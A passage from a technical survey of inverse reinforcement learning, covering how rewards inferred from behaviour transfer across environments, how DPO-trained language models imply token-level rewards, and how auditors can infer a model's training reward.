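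Several recent results bound the total error in the estimated reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) estimates the policy first and the values second, and bounds the error from each stage separately. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to choose one reward from those that fit the behaviour, and shows how accurately that reward can be estimated from a given amount of data. These bounds describe how quickly an estimate approaches the chosen reward, but they do not narrow the set of rewards that fit.

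Van der Laan and colleagues construct confidence intervals for quantities such as the difference in value between two policies. Their estimator computes the quantity from the estimated policy and dynamics, then adds a correction that removes most of the resulting bias. Because of this correction, flexible machine learning methods can be used to estimate the policy and dynamics, and the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories. They assume that the softmax rule is correct, that the discount factor is known, and that every action has at least some minimum probability in every state.

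Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with a deadline in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They measure how much worse the learned weights predict the expert's trajectories than the best available weights would. With n demonstrations, earlier bounds on this error shrank as 1/√n. Theirs shrinks as 1/n, so reducing it tenfold takes about ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred. The squared error in the weights shrinks at the same rate. When actions have deterministic outcomes and some choice of weights describes the expert exactly, no method can improve on this rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

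The bound on the weights holds only if no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour. The features "in A" and "in B" don't meet this condition, as in maximum entropy IRL, so the designer has to drop one of them or accept that the data determine only the difference between their weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also extend the earlier identification results from finite lists of states and actions to very general spaces, including continuous ones such as a car's position and wheel angle.

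More data cannot correct a wrong model of the person. If the person does not follow the softmax rule, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* still estimates a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bounds likewise apply to the best-fitting weights, whether or not those weights describe the expert well.

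Random outcomes also make the weights harder to fit, even when the model is right. One method solves a convex problem, which computers can do efficiently, but it may need more demonstrations than necessary when outcomes are random. Maximum likelihood would probably need fewer, but the problem is then no longer convex. Nobody yet knows whether any method can avoid both drawbacks, even with a small number of states.

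## 2021 to 2026: learning rewards that hold in new environments

Much of this ambiguity does no harm as long as the environment stays the same, but people often infer a reward in one environment to use it in a different one. A company might record drivers on a closed test track to build a car that can drive through a city, or a robot maker might learn a reward in a simulator with slightly wrong physics and use it on a real robot. Researchers call this transfer, which means using a reward learned in one environment to choose actions in another with different dynamics.

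### How a reward that fits can fail

In the two-room example, γ = 0.5 and the true reward is 0 in A and 1 in B. A learner watches someone go to B and stay there, and infers the shaped reward from earlier, with potentials of 0 in A and 4 in B. It stores this reward as a table with one number for each combination of room and button. An electrician then swaps the effects of the two buttons in B and leaves those in A unchanged.

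| Room and button | Learned reward | Where the button now leads | Action value under the learned reward | Reward with the shaping recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "stay" | 0 | A | 1 | 0 |
| A, "move" | 2 | B | 2 | 2 |
| B, "stay" | −1 | A | 0 | −3 |
| B, "move" | −3 | B | −3 | −1 |

An agent that plans with the learned reward presses "move" in A and "stay" in B, so it goes back and forth between the rooms. Starting from A, this has a true value of 0.5 + 0.125 + … = 2/3, whereas going to B and staying there would be worth 1. The person pressed the same buttons before the swap, so the agent would have done just as well by copying the person.

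This is consistent with the shaping theorem, because shaping is harmless in every environment if the extra reward depends on the room the agent actually reaches. When the extra reward is recomputed for the new wiring, as in the last column of the table, the best button in B is "move", which keeps the agent there. The stored table fails because its −1 for "stay" in B includes a bonus of 2 for ending the step in B, even though "stay" no longer leads there.

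Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) described this failure in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A simple version of their method learns the reward log π(a|s), which scores each action by how likely the expert was to take it. In several of their experiments, an agent with this reward kept imitating the expert's old behaviour after the environment changed.

### When outcomes are random

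The learner could instead store a reward for each transition, which depends on where the agent ends up. Shaping then does no harm, but successor redistribution can if outcomes are random, because it changes the reward for each outcome while keeping the average the same. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 4 and −2, so no behaviour in this environment can distinguish them. If the second outcome becomes certain, the action is worth 1 under the first pair of rewards and −2 under the second.

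Skalse and colleagues prove that the error can take any form. Let R₁ be the true reward, T₁ the dynamics in which the learner sees the person, and T₂ the new dynamics. Choose any number L(s,a) for each state and action. There is then a reward R₂ that is indistinguishable from R₁ under T₁ but satisfies

$$\sum_{s'}T_2(s'\mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s')=L(s,a)$$

for every state and action whose outcome probabilities have changed. The proof solves two equations for each such pair. In the example, the rewards x and y must satisfy (x + y)/2 = 1 to fit the old environment and y = L to produce the chosen number in the new one, so y = L and x = 2 − L. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions cannot be multiples of each other.

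Even a tiny change in the dynamics is enough if the rewards are large, as with the earlier door that opened 81% of the time instead of 80%. If the learner knows that every reward lies between −10 and 10, a change of one percentage point can shift the average reward by at most 0.2, so a believable limit on the size of rewards gives some protection.

The theorem applies to action values and anything computed from them, including noisy and optimal policies. It does not apply to noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments, which determine the reward for every transition that is possible in the first environment, but not for those possible only in the second. The theorem also assumes that the reward may depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution is no longer possible, but some shaping usually is. All shaping remains possible when every action has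 only one possible outcome, as in the two rooms.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

One remedy is to rule out such rewards in advance. Fu and colleagues learn a reward g(s) that depends only on the state, together with a separate shaping term:

$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

Their method, adversarial IRL, trains two programs against each other, a discriminator and an agent. The discriminator is given steps from both the expert and the agent, and estimates the probability that a step is the expert's as exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)). The agent then trains on the reward f − log π(a|s), which is high for steps that the discriminator rates as likely to be the expert's. Training alternates between the two until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's. The designer then discards h and keeps g for use in new environments.

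Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour in one environment produces the right behaviour under all dynamics if two conditions hold. The true reward must also depend only on the state, and the dynamics must be "decomposable". This means that if one function of the current state is added to another function of the next state, knowing the sum for each possible transition is enough to recover both functions, up to a constant. The two rooms meet this condition because each can lead to itself or the other. The cleaning robot that alternates between kitchen and hall does not meet it, because the hall always follows the kitchen. Adding 1 to the first function's value for the kitchen and subtracting 1 from the second function's value for the hall therefore leaves every sum unchanged.

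They also state a converse, that a reward must depend only on the state if it works under all dynamics. This again requires the true reward to depend only on the state, because a true reward that depends on actions also works under all dynamics.

On random MDPs with 16 states and four actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant. On simulated control tasks, its rewards still led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour after large changes in the dynamics, while methods that ignored shaping failed. When the environment stayed the same, it did about as well as a leading imitation method that learns no usable reward.

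These results depend on the true reward being a function of states alone. The dislike of using the door in the earlier example is about an action, so a learner limited to state-only rewards has to attribute the behaviour to something else. The restriction is sensible when the task is to reach a place, but less so when effort, manners or the means used matter.

### Changing the environment to learn more

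Another remedy is to watch the same subject in more than one environment, as when an experimental psychologist rebuilds a mouse's maze. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much an experimenter could learn this way. They assumed that the reward depends only on the state, that the subject acts optimally, and that the experimenter sees what the subject would do in every state.

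They separated two kinds of ambiguity. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant changes behaviour in no environment, so the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are just different ways of writing the same preferences. They call this representational ambiguity. Experimental ambiguity is what remains because the experimenter has not tried the right environment, and it can be removed. (A subject who is indifferent between all states is a special case, since they might behave like someone with any reward at all.)

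If the experimenter can choose any dynamics, a short series of environments is enough:

1. Put the states in pairs, and let the subject either stay in a state or switch to its partner. The choice shows which of the two is better. Repeat with the winners until only the best state is left.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. In each remaining state, offer a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.
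4. Adjust α separately for each state, halving the range of possible values each time, until the subject is nearly indifferent.

Each environment tests all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 27 environments are enough: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven for the gambles.

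Real experimenters can't send a mouse from one corner of a maze to the opposite corner in a single step, so Amin and Singh propose repeatedly choosing whichever available environment is guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the remaining rewards. They tested this on a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could place walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's reward was more than 5, even for the best of the many combinations they tried. After 25 mazes, their method reduced the largest error to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random.

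A year later, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh considered an agent that works for one person on many tasks. The person's total reward in each task is θ + R, where R is a known reward for the task, such as parking the car, and θ is an unknown reward that stays the same across tasks, such as courtesy to other drivers. If the agent can choose R, it can learn θ without changing the dynamics. It can let the person either stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth 0, and vary R until the person is indifferent. Because the agent knows R in definite units, this also determines the scale of θ, which Amin and Singh's experiments could not do.

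Usually the agent can't choose its tasks. In the second version of the problem, tasks arrive in any order, the agent proposes a policy for each, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy loses more than ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid that contains every reward still possible and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the agent draws a smaller one around the rest. Amin and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes is at most

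$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

where d is the number of unknown parameters. With ten parameters and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065 mistakes, however many tasks there are. They also prove that any method can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε).

The agent may never learn θ under these conditions. If it faces the same task every day, one demonstration is enough for it to do that task well forever, but it learns nothing that would help elsewhere. It can therefore satisfy its user for years and still be badly wrong about what the user wants.

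### Why two environments can be enough

Amin and Singh assumed that the person being observed acts perfectly optimally. Cao and colleagues proved that, for a noisily optimal person, behaviour in two environments can determine the reward up to a constant, even if the reward depends on actions. The behaviour may also come from two people who share a reward, one in each environment.

The proof applies their single-environment formula twice. Let π₁, T₁, γ₁ and v₁ be the policy, dynamics, discount factor and values in one environment, and use the subscript 2 for the other. The reward is the same in both, so for every state and action

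$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi_1(a\mid s)}{\pi_2(a\mid s)}=\Big[\gamma_1\sum_{s'}T_1(s'\mid s,a)v_1(s')-v_1(s)\Big]-\Big[\gamma_2\sum_{s'}T_2(s'\mid s,a)v_2(s')-v_2(s)\Big]$$

The observer knows the left side. On the right, the only unknowns are the values, and the equations are linear in them. Two solutions can therefore differ only by functions w₁ and w₂ that make the right side zero, or

$$w_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}T_1(s'\mid s,a)w_1(s')=w_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}T_2(s'\mid s,a)w_2(s')$$

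for every state and action. Constant functions can always satisfy this. If nothing else can, Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing. The observer then knows v₁ up to a constant, and the single-environment formula gives the reward up to a constant.

The original two rooms and the version with swapped buttons in B meet this condition. Both have γ = 0.5, and the buttons in A work the same way in both:

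- "Stay" in A gives 0.5w₁(A) = 0.5w₂(A), so w₁ and w₂ agree in A.
- "Move" in A gives w₁(A) − 0.5w₁(B) = w₂(A) − 0.5w₂(B), so they agree in B too.
- "Stay" in B gives 0.5w₁(B) = w₂(B) − 0.5w₂(A), so the value in B equals the value in A.

The reward is then determined up to an added constant, so an observer who sees the person before and after the electrician's visit can rule out the shaped table. With λ = 1, someone with the true reward presses "stay" in B about 38% of the time after the swap, because it now takes them out of the room. Someone whose reward was the shaped table would press it about 96% of the time.

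If the two records come from people with different rewards, the equations may have no solution. The observer would then know that the assumption of a shared reward was wrong.

It is hard to check Cao and colleagues' condition by considering every possible pair of functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. With n states and k actions, write the transition probabilities for action a in environment i as a matrix Tᵢ,ₐ. The observer can determine the reward up to a constant exactly when

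$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma_1T_{1,a_1}&I-\gamma_2T_{2,a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T_{1,a_k}&I-\gamma_2T_{2,a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1$$

The rank is the number of independent columns. The matrix has 2n columns, and a rank of 2n − 1 means that only the constant is left undetermined. For the original and swapped rooms, the matrix has four columns and a rank of 3. If the two environments were identical, its rank would be 2.

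For three environments, the corresponding matrix must have rank 3n − 1. A third environment can help even when no two of the three are enough. Suppose three buildings have the same three rooms and differ only in whether one button leads to the first, second or third room. Comparing two buildings shows how two of the rooms differ in reward but leaves the other room undetermined. All three buildings together determine the reward.

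A change in how much someone cares about the future can replace a change in the dynamics. This works in a single environment only if the actions affect the next state in the way needed to determine a state-only reward. The two rooms meet this condition, so watching someone at γ = 0.5 and again at γ = 0.9 would be enough, as long as the observer knows both values.

Rolland and colleagues also found a case where no number of environments is enough to determine the reward. Suppose the state includes the weather, which no one can affect. An observer can then never learn from a person's behaviour how much they like rain. This doesn't matter in environments where the weather remains beyond anyone's control, since every policy gets the same amount of rain. For such cases, the researchers give a condition under which a reward that fits two experts is good enough for a particular third environment,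 even though it may not be the true one. They also show that the reward is easier to determine if it is known to be a weighted sum of a few features.

### How different the environments must be

The rank test gives a yes-or-no answer and assumes exact knowledge of each policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) showed that two environments can pass the test and still be almost useless in practice.

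Their example has two states, and the person wants to be in state 1. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 75% whatever the person does. In the other, that probability is 25%, except that one special action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The environments pass the rank test for any β above zero, but the person has almost no influence in either, so they choose almost at random. If β is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, someone who wants to be in state 1 takes the special action 49.8% of the time, and someone who wants to avoid state 1 takes it 50.2% of the time. It would take well over 100,000 observed choices to tell these people apart reliably.

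A learner with less data might easily infer the exact opposite of the true reward. The mistake would be obvious in an environment where state 0 always leads to state 1 and the person can then choose to stay or leave. The person would leave about 34% of the time under the true reward and about 64% under the reversed one.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are by an angle. For each environment, the shaping terms that behaviour cannot reveal form a flat space, like a line or a plane, in the space of all rewards. Behaviour in each environment narrows the true reward to a shifted copy of that environment's flat space, so the reward lies where the two copies cross. If they cross at a narrow angle, a small error in the position of either copy moves the crossing point a long way. When two lines in a plane cross at 90°, a point within a distance δ of both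 is at most 1.4δ from the crossing, but when they cross at 1°, it can be about 115δ away.

Ignoring the direction that only adds a constant, the angle between the original rooms and those with swapped buttons in B is about 37°. Swapping the buttons in both rooms raises it to about 53°. In the example with β = 0.01, the angle is less than half a degree.

A reward learned from two experts in sufficiently different environments provably performs well under any dynamics, provided that the experts are close enough to optimal under the learned reward. It is also proven that a reward learned from only one expert performs well after small enough changes to the dynamics. Exact transfer is a stricter standard, which requires knowing the reward up to a constant if the new dynamics could vary freely within even a small range.

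### Choosing environments to save demonstrations

Changing an environment is usually easier than collecting another demonstration. A robotics laboratory can change the weight of an object or the friction of a table, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. In 2024, Buening and colleagues proposed collecting demonstrations in the environment where the current estimate of the reward was likely to perform worst. The resulting rewards transferred better to new environments than those learned from randomly chosen environments, but the method came with no guarantee about how many demonstrations it would need.

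*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gave such a guarantee. Its learner has a fixed list of environments and aims to do well in the worst of them. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and is the same in every environment, and that the expert is noisily optimal with a known noise level.

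The method estimates how much the expert's behaviour in each environment would change if the reward weights changed in a given direction. A large effect means that a few demonstrations reveal a lot about that direction, while shaping has no effect at all. Let H_P be a matrix that contains these effects for environment P, and let H be the sum of the matrices for all the demonstrations so far. The learner next asks for a demonstration in the environment with the largest

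$$\max_v\frac{v^{\top}H_P\,v}{v^{\top}H\,v}$$

where v is any direction about which the list of environments could reveal something. The ratio is large if P reveals a lot about a direction that the learner knows little about. Early estimates of the reward are too poor to guide this choice, so the method begins by taking the environments in turn.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after this warm-up, the loss in the worst environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of environments on the list affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. An environment outside the list may add a further loss that more demonstrations cannot reduce, because part of the reward may matter there but in none of the listed environments.

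In one test, an agent had to reach one of three goals in a maze, and the learner could choose from 100 mazes. The theory does not cover the method without the warm-up, but that version needed only 20 demonstrations to match the performance that taking mazes in turn reached after 100. The version with the warm-up took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with it.

The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the other squares are equally good.

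Another test used random environments with 20 states and five actions. The training environments either all differed from one another by about the same amount or were a mixture of similar and very different ones. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers measured the learner's worst loss over 1,000 environments it had not seen.

| Method | Loss × 100, equally different | Loss × 100, mixed |
|---|---|---|
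| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert's policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments are equally different, taking them in turn does almost as well as choosing them actively, so variety matters more than selection. Rewards do not always transfer better than copied behaviour. The last two rows show that, with demonstrations from only one environment, the inferred reward did worse than copying the expert. All of these environments were small enough to solve exactly, and the experts were simulated.

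### Planning for one known destination

Sometimes the designer has expert demonstrations from only one environment but knows where the agent will work next. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer also has records of states and actions from the second environment. These records contain no rewards and need not come from an expert.

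Hao and colleagues solve the equations for the original and new environments together, instead of estimating the reward first and then planning with it in the new environment. Estimating the reward first carries any error in the estimate into the planning. When the equations are solved together, errors in solving the first environment's equations cancel out of the answer for the second, to a first approximation. The two approaches give the same answer with unlimited data and differ only in how they handle sampling error. Experiments with a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

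Neither approach removes the ambiguity of a single environment. Both require the designer to fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy, as economists do with an anchor action, and the result is only as good as that choice. In the earlier example, the person leaves A 80% of the time and stays in B 90% of the time. If the electrician now swaps the buttons in A, the best plan there depends on what the designer assumed. If the designer assumed that pressing "stay" is worth 0, the best plan is to press "move", which now keeps the agent in A forever. If the designer assumed that pressing "move" is worth 0, the best plan is to press "stay" and go to B.

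### Teaching one reward across several environments

A teacher who knows what they want can choose the environments and the lessons. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study four kinds of lesson: demonstrations, comparisons of two trajectories, corrections to a trajectory, and emergency stops. They treat a stop as a sign that the person would rather the robot stay where it is than carry on. They assume that the reward in every environment is the same weighted sum of known features. In the limit where the teacher makes no mistakes, each lesson gives one or more linear inequalities that the weights must satisfy.

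The best kind of lesson depended on how many the teacher could give. With only five, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible weights, because a demonstration shows that the chosen actions were better than all the alternatives, while each of the other lessons gives only one inequality. With unlimited lessons, comparisons did best because they can rank trajectories that no sensible demonstrator would follow. But even unlimited lessons in one environment can leave some weights undetermined.

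Their algorithm therefore chooses environments first, repeatedly adding the one that contributes the most new inequalities, and then looks for low-effort lessons that convey those inequalities. Agents taught this way lost less reward in new environments than agents that received the same amount of feedback spread evenly. Larian and colleagues' teacher can work out which inequalities matter because it already has the true weights. A person who had those weights could write them down instead of teaching, so for human teachers the result is better read as advice about where to give lessons. A robot may learn more from lessons in a second building than from another week in the first.

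## 2023 to 2026: environments and rewards in language model training

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. When the model writes text, the dynamics never change, because adding a token has the same effect in every conversation. Developers usually start with a model that imitates existing text, then train it with rewards to make its answers more useful, less offensive or more often correct.

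### Text generation as a decision process

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each action appends one token to it. The starting state is drawn from a distribution over prompts, the process stops when the model writes an end marker, and there is usually no discounting.

Since the state contains the whole text, a reward can depend on anything in it, such as whether the last sentence contradicts the first. The disadvantage is that the number of states is very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers, so a reward learned from examples has to generalise to answers nobody has judged.

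In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict their choices, using the softmax formula for noisy comparisons, and the language model then trains to score highly. The score r(x,y) for answer y to prompt x usually arrives only with the last token. Developers also penalise the model for moving too far from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model as it was before this stage. If training includes an entropy bonus with weight β, the reward for each token is

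$$r_t=\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)+\begin{cases}r(x,y)&\text{if the answer ends here}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training can also give rewards before the model finishes its output. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) studies models that write out a path through a network, one stop per token. One reward is given only at the end, if the whole path is valid. Another gives a positive reward for reaching the target and an immediate penalty for each jump between unconnected stops.

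If two ways of rewarding tokens give every complete answer the same total, they can differ only by potential shaping. Each partial text can be reached in only one way, so the difference between the two running totals depends only on the text so far, and that difference is the potential. A developer can therefore spread a final score over the tokens in any way that keeps each answer's total. The best policy stays the same, but the model may learn much faster.

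This simplicity is lost when the model interacts with anything outside its own text. *Q-SFT* (2024) applies the same formalism to dialogue and control tasks with several turns. In a dialogue, the next state includes the other person's reply, which the model cannot predict with certainty. An agent that uses tools may search the web, run code or edit files. The results depend on servers and files that the agent may never have seen, and the same command can give a different result later. The text so far therefore records only what the agent has observed, not the full state. The reward often comes from a program that tests the result or from another model that grades it.

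### The reward implied by a preference-trained model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) found a mapping between policies and rewards that makes this possible. It treats the whole answer as a single action, and starts from the usual aim of RLHF:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

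The second average, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

This is the softmax rule, except that it starts from the reference model's probabilities instead of treating all answers alike. The factor Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

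$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. Training can therefore use β log(π/π_ref) as the reward in the comparison formula and adjust π directly to make people's choices as probable as possible. In the original tests, DPO did about as well as earlier RLHF methods or better, with almost no tuning.

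Suppose β = 1 and there are two possible answers. The reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and the trained model gives them 80% and 20%. The implied rewards are log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47 and log(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92, a difference of 1.39. The true rewards could be 1.39 and 0, or 101.39 and 100, since both pairs lead to the same trained model.

This free term is a case of potential shaping. If the whole answer is one action, each task goes directly from a prompt to an end state with zero potential, so shaping subtracts the prompt's potential Φ(x) from the reward of every answer. Setting Φ(x) = β log Z(x) turns the true reward into β log(π*/π_ref). This potential is also the optimal value of the prompt, including the KL penalty. The reward implicit in a DPO model is thus the true reward shaped by the optimal values, which are also the potential that makes learning easiest in ordinary reward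 shaping.

The implied reward can therefore rank answers to the same prompt but not answers to different prompts, so a developer could not use it to find the prompts on which the model does worst. If people also compared answers to different prompts, the reward would be determined up to a single constant.

All of this assumes that training reaches the optimum for every prompt, but a real model must generalise from a limited set of comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well its policies generalise compared with an explicit reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) calculates how training on one example changes the implied reward of another answer. The change depends partly on which tokens the two share, so an equally good answer in different words may benefit less.

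### Rewards for single tokens

The DPO derivation treats an answer as one action, but the model chooses its tokens one by one. Rafailov and colleagues repeated the derivation in the token-level MDP. The best policy there is exp((Q* − V*)/β), as in Cao and colleagues' formula with β in place of λ. Combining it with the Bellman equation gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

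The right side is the true reward for the token plus potential shaping with Φ = V* and no discounting. When summed over a whole answer, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt.

For example, suppose the prompt is "What is the largest city in the United States?" The first token can be "New" or "Los", and the second can be "York" or "Angeles". The reference model assigns probability one half to each option at each step. Let β = 1, and suppose only "New York" earns a score of 1.

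| Answer | Score at the end | Implied reward, first token | Implied reward, second token | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 0.26 | −0.62 | −0.36 |
| Los York | 0 | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Los Angeles | 0 | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |

The right answer still scores exactly 1 more than the others, but the reward now comes at the token that makes the answer right or wrong. After "Los", no second token can make the answer right, so the second token gets zero. Training on comparisons of whole answers can therefore teach a model which token was the mistake, if the training gets close to the optimum.

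Rafailov and colleagues looked for this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model that they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250,000 dollars and the position to a management one. The implied rewards singled out the false salary and position and changed little elsewhere. This agrees with the theory, but a few examples can't show how often it happens.

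They also proved that any token-level reward has an equivalent of the form β log(π/π_ref) that predicts the same comparisons. Every language model, even one never trained on a reward, is optimal for some token-level reward. The existence of such a reward is therefore not evidence of what anyone trained the model to do.

The level of the implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), can also mislead. DPO only needs to widen the gap in this reward between preferred and rejected answers, and during training a model often becomes less likely to write even the preferred ones. This need not be a fault, because developers usually train the reference model on the preferred answers first, so those answers tend to resemble the ones it writes. Averaged over the reference model's own answers, the implied reward equals minus β times a KL divergence, so it starts at zero and falls as the trained model diverges from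 the reference.

If the implied reward is a real objective, searching hard for its maximum should have the usual side effects of over-optimization. Rafailov and colleagues showed that searching for a DPO model's most probable answer is equivalent to searching for the answer with the highest reward, including the penalty for leaving the reference model. Keeping five candidate texts at each step, instead of one, raised the model's win rate against people's preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five candidates, the summaries became much longer and won less often.

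The shaping in these rewards does no harm in new settings when the model only writes text, because a token always has the same effect. But when an agent uses tools, V*(s′) depends on what the tools are likely to return, so these rewards can fail after a website or file system changes, as the stored table did in the rewired rooms.

### Inferring a model's training reward from its behaviour

A developer knows which reward they used to train a model, but an outside auditor may not. Auditors do have advantages over someone inferring people's goals from their behaviour, because they can ask the model the same question thousands of times and can often compare it with the version from before reward training.

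Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used a known reward to train two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to avoid toxic language. They then tried to infer that reward with a maximum margin method like Abbeel and Ng's. For each prompt, they paired a non-toxic output from the trained model with a toxic output from the original. The method searched for a weighted sum of the model's internal features that scored the non-toxic text higher.

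The inferred rewards classified held-out sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, slightly better than the original reward. When Joselowitz and colleagues retrained the smaller model with the inferred reward, its probability of writing toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. For the larger model, both rewards lowered this probability only from 23.7% to about 22%.

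These results show that the method finds a good toxicity classifier, but not that it finds the training reward, because the pairs already separated toxic from non-toxic text. An auditor who did not suspect that toxicity was the target could not have chosen those pairs. The fitted reward was also unstable: Joselowitz and colleagues saved a version after each of 60 rounds of fitting, and eight versions classified about equally well but differed in how strongly they rewarded good text or penalised bad text. All eight come from fitting the behaviour of one model, so the differences between them contain no information about people, although Joselowitz and colleagues regard the variety as a strength that reflects the range of human preferences.

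In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) gave extra weight to the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They trained four models with 135 million to 410 million parameters against a public toxicity classifier and collected 20,000 pairs for each. They compared their method with ordinary maximum margin and maximum entropy IRL.

They measured both how well each inferred reward classifies text and how far it is from the true one. The classification score, F1, is 1 for a perfect classifier. The distance compares the two sets of scores after removing differences of scale and a constant, and runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for exact opposites. These are the results for the 410-million-parameter model:

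| Method | How it picks the hard pairs | F1 | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | – | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | – | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware maximum margin | Known toxicity labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy | Known toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware maximum margin | Small or wrong margins | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy | Small or wrong margins | 0.802 | 0.822 |

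Better prediction did not mean better recovery of the reward here, since the best classifier is further from the true reward than either baseline. Patel and colleagues write that this classifier has the lowest distance, but their own figures contradict this. The rewards closest to the true reward needed toxicity labels, which an auditor has only after guessing what the training was about.

Prediction may be enough for practical use. Retraining a model with a failure-aware reward lowered its toxicity rate to about 6%, compared with about 9% for a standard IRL reward and 4% for the true reward. Patel and colleagues also prove that stricter requirements on the hard pairs leave fewer possible rewards. This helps only if the true reward is still among them. The requirements could exclude it, because a trained model sometimes gives a worse answer than the original by chance, and such pairs are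 likely to be among the hard ones.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, Llama-2-7B, without choosing a property such as toxicity in advance. Their learner is given one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and learns a score that identifies the trained model's answer. With unlimited data, the best possible score is log(π/π_ref) plus any function of the prompt. This is again DPO's implied reward, up to scale, but stored in a separate network whose parts researchers can examine.

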